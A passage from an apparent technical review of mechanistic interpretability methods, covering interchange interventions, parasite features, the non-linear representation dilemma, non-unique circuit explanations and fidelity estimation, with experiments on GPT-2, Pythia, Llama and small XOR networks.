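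Wu and colleagues also offer another description of the copying network. Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₁ − h₂. The output is then

p − q + h₃ = x − x + x

On this description, the network copies its input along more than one route, and two of the contributions cancel. Swapping p alone breaks the cancellation and gives the source's value. The mathematics gives no reason to call h₁ and h₂ the real parts and p and q the artificial ones. Makelov and colleagues concede this and that their case depends on treating components such as MLP blocks as meaningful units. They think cancellation is the less likely account of GPT-2, because it would require nearly every MLP block between two communicating components to contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. The result with random weights supports them, because the model did not learn the cancelling signals that appear in a random block.

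The two groups also disagree about what counts as a successful patch. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers. Wu and colleagues got 4% in their own experiment and interpret this as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing behaviour, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so the patch's 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to the same task, and that three effects of this size together would change the answer.

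Wu and colleagues have the stronger case on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The search only had to find a direction that makes the model give the source's answer for that pair, and many directions could do that without working for any other fact. DAS learns its directions from data, so researchers should test them on examples not used in training. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

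A researcher who followed Wu and colleagues' standards would have rejected the MLP direction because its IIA was low, and the fact-changing directions because nobody had tested them on new facts. Their reply left open whether a direction could score well on new examples and still be spurious.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that two directions that are causally unrelated in the network can together imitate a variable of the proposed algorithm. Such a combination is called a *parasite feature*. As in the earlier construction, one direction, d, separates inputs and the other, s, steers the output, but d no longer has to be invisible to later layers, and s no longer has to be dormant. The network can use both directions for other purposes.

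They prove that a linear alignment map can find such a feature under three conditions:

1. A steering direction s exists. Whenever an activation's value along s is above δₛ the output is of one kind, and whenever it is below −δₛ the output is of the other kind.
2. A separating direction d exists. One group of inputs always has values above δ_d along it, and the other group always has values below −δ_d.
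3. The directions are not parallel, and gap/spread > (max + δₛ)/(2δ_d).

Here "max" is the largest absolute value of any natural activation along s, and "gap" is the smallest distance between a natural activation and a steering threshold. "Spread" is the largest difference along d between two inputs in the same group.

The third condition follows from what the map must do. The map takes the difference between source and base along d, multiplies it by a factor k, and moves the activation that far along s. A swap within one group must not change the output, so k × spread must be smaller than the gap. A swap between groups must move even the most extreme activation past the opposite threshold, so 2kδ_d must be at least max + δₛ. A suitable k exists when the inequality holds. For example, if δ_d = 5, δₛ = 2, max = 4, gap = 1 and spread = 1, k can be any value from 0.6 up to but not including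 1.

These conditions don't require the network to connect d with s. But the proof also needs the network to give the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs before any swap, a condition the list omits. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so if the network and the algorithm disagree beforehand, they still disagree afterwards.

Ordinary DAS uses rotations, which must read and write along the same direction and cannot amplify the difference. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, including that δ_d exceeds max + δₛ. The example above doesn't meet this condition, since 5 is less than 6. Their main experiments use maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the coordinates, and the intervention swaps one of those two.

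### Gender that controls verbs and carries that add three

The first experiment tests a rule that no competent model of English should follow. Under this rule, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Sutter and colleagues found a direction in pythia-1b that appears to implement the rule. Swapping in a value from a sentence about a man or a woman shifted the model towards a singular or plural verb, respectively, on sentences not used to find the direction. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because the model doesn't follow the rule on ordinary inputs, but the same mechanism operates here.

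The evidence that the extra flexibility is to blame is mixed across models. Rotations had a weaker effect in pythia-1b, but in GPT-2 medium they did about as well as the more flexible maps. At its best layer, a rotation made the intended verb form about 13 times as likely relative to the other form. Sutter and colleagues do not say whether these rotations also found parasite features, but it is hard to see what else the rotations could have found.

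The second experiment is more worrying because the proposed algorithm is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B solves more than 99% of two-digit addition problems, and a published benchmark suggests that the model might use a variable for whether the units column produces a carry. If so, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible maps revealed a subspace in layer 20 where the swap worked.

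Sutter and colleagues found that removing this two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests that the model doesn't use it to add. Removing two random dimensions gave an average accuracy of 99.12%. This evidence is not conclusive, because later layers can compensate for a removal.

The other result is more convincing. Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to change the answer by an amount other than 10, such as 3, when the carry changed. It reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every amount from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition adds 3 because of a carry. If the search can find a carry that adds any of these amounts, finding one that adds 10 is not evidence that the model works that way. The model may still use a carry, perhaps encoded nonlinearly, but this subspace doesn't show that it does.

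These experiments also weaken Makelov and colleagues' advice to search in the residual stream, which they gave because no information at a given token can bypass it. Sutter and colleagues found both of these parasite features in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues' defence is also harder to apply here. One can describe cancelling copies of an input as hidden structure in the network, but a method that finds a rule linking gender to verb number, and nine false rules of arithmetic, is too permissive for its successes to mean anything on their own.

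### Mapping the outputs around a feature

Sutter and colleagues propose a way to tell parasitic features from faithful ones. Their maps use a plane of two coordinates, so they can try every part of it:

1. Mark where natural inputs fall in the plane.
2. Choose points across the plane, including places where no natural input falls.
3. For each point, take a random prompt, move its activation to that point, and let the model finish.
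4. Colour the point according to how the output changed.

If a feature is faithful, natural inputs should already lie in the region that produces their own kind of output. Sutter and colleagues checked this with subject-verb agreement. Sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region for plural verbs. Moving from one group to the other therefore also changes whether the verb is singular or plural.

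The two parasitic features looked different. Natural inputs formed two groups, carry and no carry, along one diagonal of the plane, in an area where the output did not change. The regions that raised or lowered the answer lay at either end of the other diagonal, at right angles to the first, and only the map's swap connected the two directions.

The right angle is the less reliable of these two signs. The map can stretch the plane, which changes angles, and two directions could be unrelated in the network without being perpendicular. The other sign, whether natural inputs lie in the matching output region, does not depend on how the plane is drawn. Sutter and colleagues also compared the two parasitic features with only one faithful feature, so it is unclear how often the test would misclassify other features.

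The test is practical only for very small subspaces. The subspace from Boundless DAS for the carry in Olmo had more than 2,000 dimensions, too many to sweep through completely. For subspaces of that size, researchers could train the same search on rules the network cannot be following, such as a carry that adds 3, and see whether it succeeds just as often.

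## Whether intervention results single out one structure

The same search could find a carry in Llama-3.1-8B that adds 3 instead of 10, so a high score alone does not support even a plausible account of a network. The support also depends on how many rival accounts would score equally well. Calling a result "the circuit" or "the algorithm" assumes unique decomposition. Similarly, statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it.

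### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used exhaustive search to test whether intervention results single out one structure. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They fixed the behaviour to explain and the criteria for success, so the explanations that met those criteria were competing answers to the same question.

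One study looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. It then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates such as AND and OR, requiring only that each neuron's activations separate its inputs as the gate would. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent labellings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms:

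(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

One study mapped each candidate algorithm's intermediate steps to groups of neurons and tested the mappings with interchange interventions. It found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, including some for each algorithm.

The totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list the results for another XOR network in detail, including 24 labellings of a single circuit. Its two second-layer neurons are called P and Q here. In one labelling, the output is 1 whenever P is 0. In another, it is 1 only when P is 0 and Q is 1. These labellings disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces. A researcher could create that state by taking P's value from the input (0, 1) and Q's from (1, 1), but the labelling test doesn't require interventions. The result would be informative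 only if the network processes this combination as it would a normal state, which is the assumption of free recombination.

For the same network, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR had perfect placements. Two of these are copies of the other two with some intermediate values negated, and the longer formulas only add a redundant step to the shorter ones. All four amount to checking whether at least one input is 1, checking whether both are, and combining the answers. The main remaining ambiguity is which of two neurons carries the first check. The disagreement in the first network is more serious, because its two algorithms have different intermediate steps.

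Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit labelling. Restricting the choice to the sparsest circuits still left more than one candidate.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models perform many tasks with the same parts, so they might allow fewer explanations of each task than these counts suggest. But size alone doesn't seem to reduce the number. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, just the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

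### Why any network can match any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues placed variables on groups of neurons. Distributed abstraction also allows an invertible alignment map to transform the activations first, which greatly increases the number of possible matches. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map may be any invertible function, any algorithm can be matched to any network that meets five conditions:

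1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has activations that lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
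5. The network already gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

The proof in effect uses the map as a lookup table. Take an algorithm with one intermediate variable, V:

1. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can write the value of V in one coordinate and a full record of the input in the others.
2. A swap combines the source's value of V with the base's record. If V has the same value on both inputs, nothing changes and the network's answer is already right.
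3. If the values differ, no ordinary input produces the combination. The map is therefore free to choose which activation it stands for, and it chooses one that leads to the algorithm's answer.
4. The combinations can be listed, while activations vary continuously, so there is room to give each combination its own activation and keep the map invertible.

For algorithms with more variables, Sutter and colleagues repeat the argument layer by layer and store a record of earlier variables in the spare coordinates.

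Building this map requires knowing the algorithm's output for every possible swap and the network's response to every activation the map might produce. Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting". The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

### Matching models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested how well such maps can be learned. They used reversible neural networks as alignment maps and added layers to make them more flexible. On the hierarchical equality task, these maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% in small networks with random weights.

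Sutter and colleagues then tested indirect object identification (IOI) in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names followed the pattern ABAB ("A and B … A gave it to") or ABBA. It answered B for the first pattern and A for the second. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. The trained 31M and 70M models, which never learned the task, scored lower than their untrained versions. They suggest that late in training the activations of these small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to reach.

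The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they fail the fifth condition. They cannot complete the sentences, so the ability must come from the map. Swapping a sentence with itself would be an easy way to show this, because it would leave an untrained model's usual wrong answers in place. But a test set of random pairs would contain few or no such swaps.

The 410M model begins to learn IOI at around training step 3,000. As training continued, simpler maps became sufficient:

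| Alignment map | IIA for the 410M model during training |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | nearly perfect only when fully trained |

The rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This suggests that the model learned a simple encoding of the sentence pattern during training, which the rotation found. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this reading but say they cannot justify it formally. The rotation also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the rotation may have learned part of the task.

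Flexible maps did not match every algorithm in practice. On hierarchical equality, an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the network did encode this identity but that the map was too small to use it.

### What a restriction on maps assumes

Restricting the map to rotations makes a high IIA informative again, but it assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly. A rotation will miss a concept that is encoded nonlinearly, as in the small recurrent networks with onion codes. Allowing nonlinear maps removes that assumption, but then a high IIA may mean very little. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

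The choice of map also affects where researchers think a computation happens. With rotations, the equality variables were much harder to find in the third layer of the small network than in the first, which suggests that the network no longer used them by then. This difference disappeared with flexible maps.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example that needs no training. The usual algorithm for hierarchical equality compares the first pair of objects, compares the second pair, and checks whether the two results agree. The circuit in their example has only two intermediate values. D₁ is whether the first pair matches, and D₂ is the final answer, computed from all four objects in one step. The circuit never compares the second pair separately, but an invertible map can replace D₂ with a new variable, "D₁ and D₂ agree",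 which always equals the result of comparing the second pair. Under this map the circuit counts as running the usual algorithm, although changing only the first comparison requires overriding D₁ and also replacing the rule that computes D₂.

Geiger and colleagues question whether such a circuit implements the algorithm. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, so the claim that a network runs an algorithm is incomplete until someone names the class. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the same problem in the 1980s and 1990s, arguing that loose rules for matching physical states to computational ones make claims about computation trivial.

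Linear maps are a reasonable default for language models. As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model encoded a causal variable nonlinearly. However, most researchers had searched only with linear maps, which weakens this evidence.

### Simplicity, new inputs and untrained networks

One way out of the dilemma is to allow nonlinear maps but penalise complexity. Researchers who use probes have argued over the same trade-off, because a complex probe can memorise a property that the network does not use. They proposed several ways to measure or control complexity but never agreed on one. A strict limit is not enough, since *Parasite Features* later showed experimentally that even rotations and linear maps can produce spurious matches.

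Researchers could also prefer simpler algorithms. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that matches an algorithm except on one pair of inputs, which it wrongly treats as the same. A second algorithm with that mistake built in would match the network perfectly. The first, simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, because it lets researchers describe the network's response as an error and may predict more elsewhere. The algorithm with the highest IIA is therefore not always the best explanation.

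Testing on new inputs is a stronger check. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing on IOI, the flexible map's IIA was low, as would be expected of a lookup table with no entries for the new names. But the same kind of map did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the test inputs have to differ in a way that matters. Passing is also not proof, since the parasite feature linking a subject's gender to the verb form worked on sentences outside the training set.

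Untrained networks provide a baseline. If a map scores 100% on random weights, the same score on a trained model is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The baseline rules out the eight-layer map on IOI but not the rotation. It cannot rule out every spurious match, because a parasite feature needs both directions that separate inputs and directions that steer outputs, and a trained network may have more of either kind than an untrained one.

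### Several descriptions at once

Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which are based on different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that reliably lets us do so may be good enough. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also assumes that neither circuits nor alignment maps are unique, and uses simplified representations to compare circuits.

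Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a more realist view, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations for researchers to extract. Whether several explanations can be true together depends on what they claim. Two of the 85 XOR circuits can both be *sufficient*, meaning either could do the task without the rest of the network. But if they use different neurons and each is claimed to be how the intact network reaches its answer, at least one claim is wrong or incomplete. The comparison with physics helps only if the rival explanations also predict the same result for every intervention, and the usual tests cover only some interventions.

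### Models that agree on every tested input

The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* reduces the problem to a few variables. A model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. An intermediate variable copies X₁, and the output copies the intermediate variable. X₂ has no effect on the output. Only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are considered.

The proposed explanation is a chain in which Y₁ sets Y₂ and Y₂ sets Y₃. Suppose a researcher matches Y₁ to X₂, the input that does nothing, and matches Y₂ and Y₃ to the intermediate variable and the output. Every prediction is correct on both inputs, and so is every prediction about setting the intermediate variable to 0 or 1. The explanation therefore qualifies as a causal abstraction, although it has the wrong input as the cause. On the input (1, 0), the explanation predicts 0 but the model outputs 1.

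Commenters reply that any causal model needs assumptions about its inputs, and that this explanation should just state the condition X₁ = X₂. The post's author answers that the condition would make the predictions correct, but the explanation would still be wrong about the mechanism, even on those two inputs. The author also generalises the first point in a reply under the post, saying that for any model and any finite list of inputs, another model behaves identically on the list and differently on the next input.

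An experimenter could solve the puzzle by changing X₁ alone, but the abstraction test in the post excludes this experiment because it allows interventions only on intermediate variables. The change would also produce (1, 0), a state that never occurs in the range under study, as with setting both P and Q to 0 in the XOR network. To separate explanations that agree on every natural state, researchers have to create unnatural states, and they need free recombination to interpret the results. This is harmless in the small model because its rules are known, but in a language model the new state might activate a hidden pathway.

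### The inputs on which an abstraction holds

An IIA of, say, 0.78 doesn't show where an explanation fails. To find out, Li, Tan and colleagues, in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, draw an *interchangeability graph* in which each point is an input. They connect two inputs if swapping the relevant activations between them, in both directions, always gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The explanation holds completely on any group in which every input connects to every other. In practice, they look for groups with at least 98% of the possible connections, then train a classifier to predict whether new inputs belong to the group.

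Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each term is a simple comparison between tokens. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. Interventions on it worked mainly on inputs where "o₁ and o₂" was false. On those inputs the answer is just o₃, so the subspace probably held o₃. They then added "o₁ and o₂" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which led them to o₁.

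They conclude that the model computes the formula in this form rather than the equivalent (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃). The steps they found support this, but an equally thorough search for "o₁ or o₃" and "o₂ or o₃" would make the conclusion safer, because one of Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks matched two different algorithms at once.

In another test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model retrieves the answer by the statement's position. Only 24% of input pairs were connected, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last. A classifier based on the model's internal features picked out new inputs on which the interchange intervention accuracy was 98%.

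A high score within a group can also be trivial. Li and colleagues tested a subspace meant to hold a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, where the overall IIA was only 14.3%. They found two groups with an IIA of about 98%, one mostly of English-speaking cities and the other mostly of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect would also score well. Li and colleagues take this result to mean that the subspace fails to represent language in general.

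The graph makes a claim narrower and more accurate, but it does not make the explanation unique. Restricting the inputs can even allow more explanations to fit the results. For example, the hypotheses "this subspace holds o₃" and "this subspace holds the final answer" make the same predictions on inputs where "o₁ and o₂" is false, so only inputs outside that group can distinguish them.

### The interventions a score covers

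An IIA also depends on which interventions the researcher samples. Asiaee, in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes this dependence explicit by defining fidelity as

F = 1 − average of d(X, I)

Here d measures, from 0 to 1, how much the network and its explanation disagree on an input X under an intervention I. The researcher must state how X and I are drawn. Asiaee then calculates confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results and whenever they stop.

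The choice of interventions can matter more than the choice of explanation. Asiaee reduced one layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 neurons to 256 in several ways. In each test, every remaining neuron had some chance of receiving its value from another image.

| How the layer was simplified | Fidelity, 10% chance of a swap | Fidelity, 50% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the neurons that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
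| Merge neurons with learned linear rules | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep neurons at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A researcher could call all three simplifications faithful by reporting only the first column, or reject all three by reporting only the second. Swapping half the neurons also produces stranger mixtures, so the lower scores may partly reflect states that never occur in the original network.

Asiaee states that the method deals with estimation (how precisely a score is known), not identification (whether the score picks out the right causal structure). For example, on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee restored the clean outputs of circuits with 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads during runs on corrupted prompts. Each circuit recovered 95.9% to 97.2% of the original logit difference on average, and all five passed a threshold of 95% recovery with 95% confidence.
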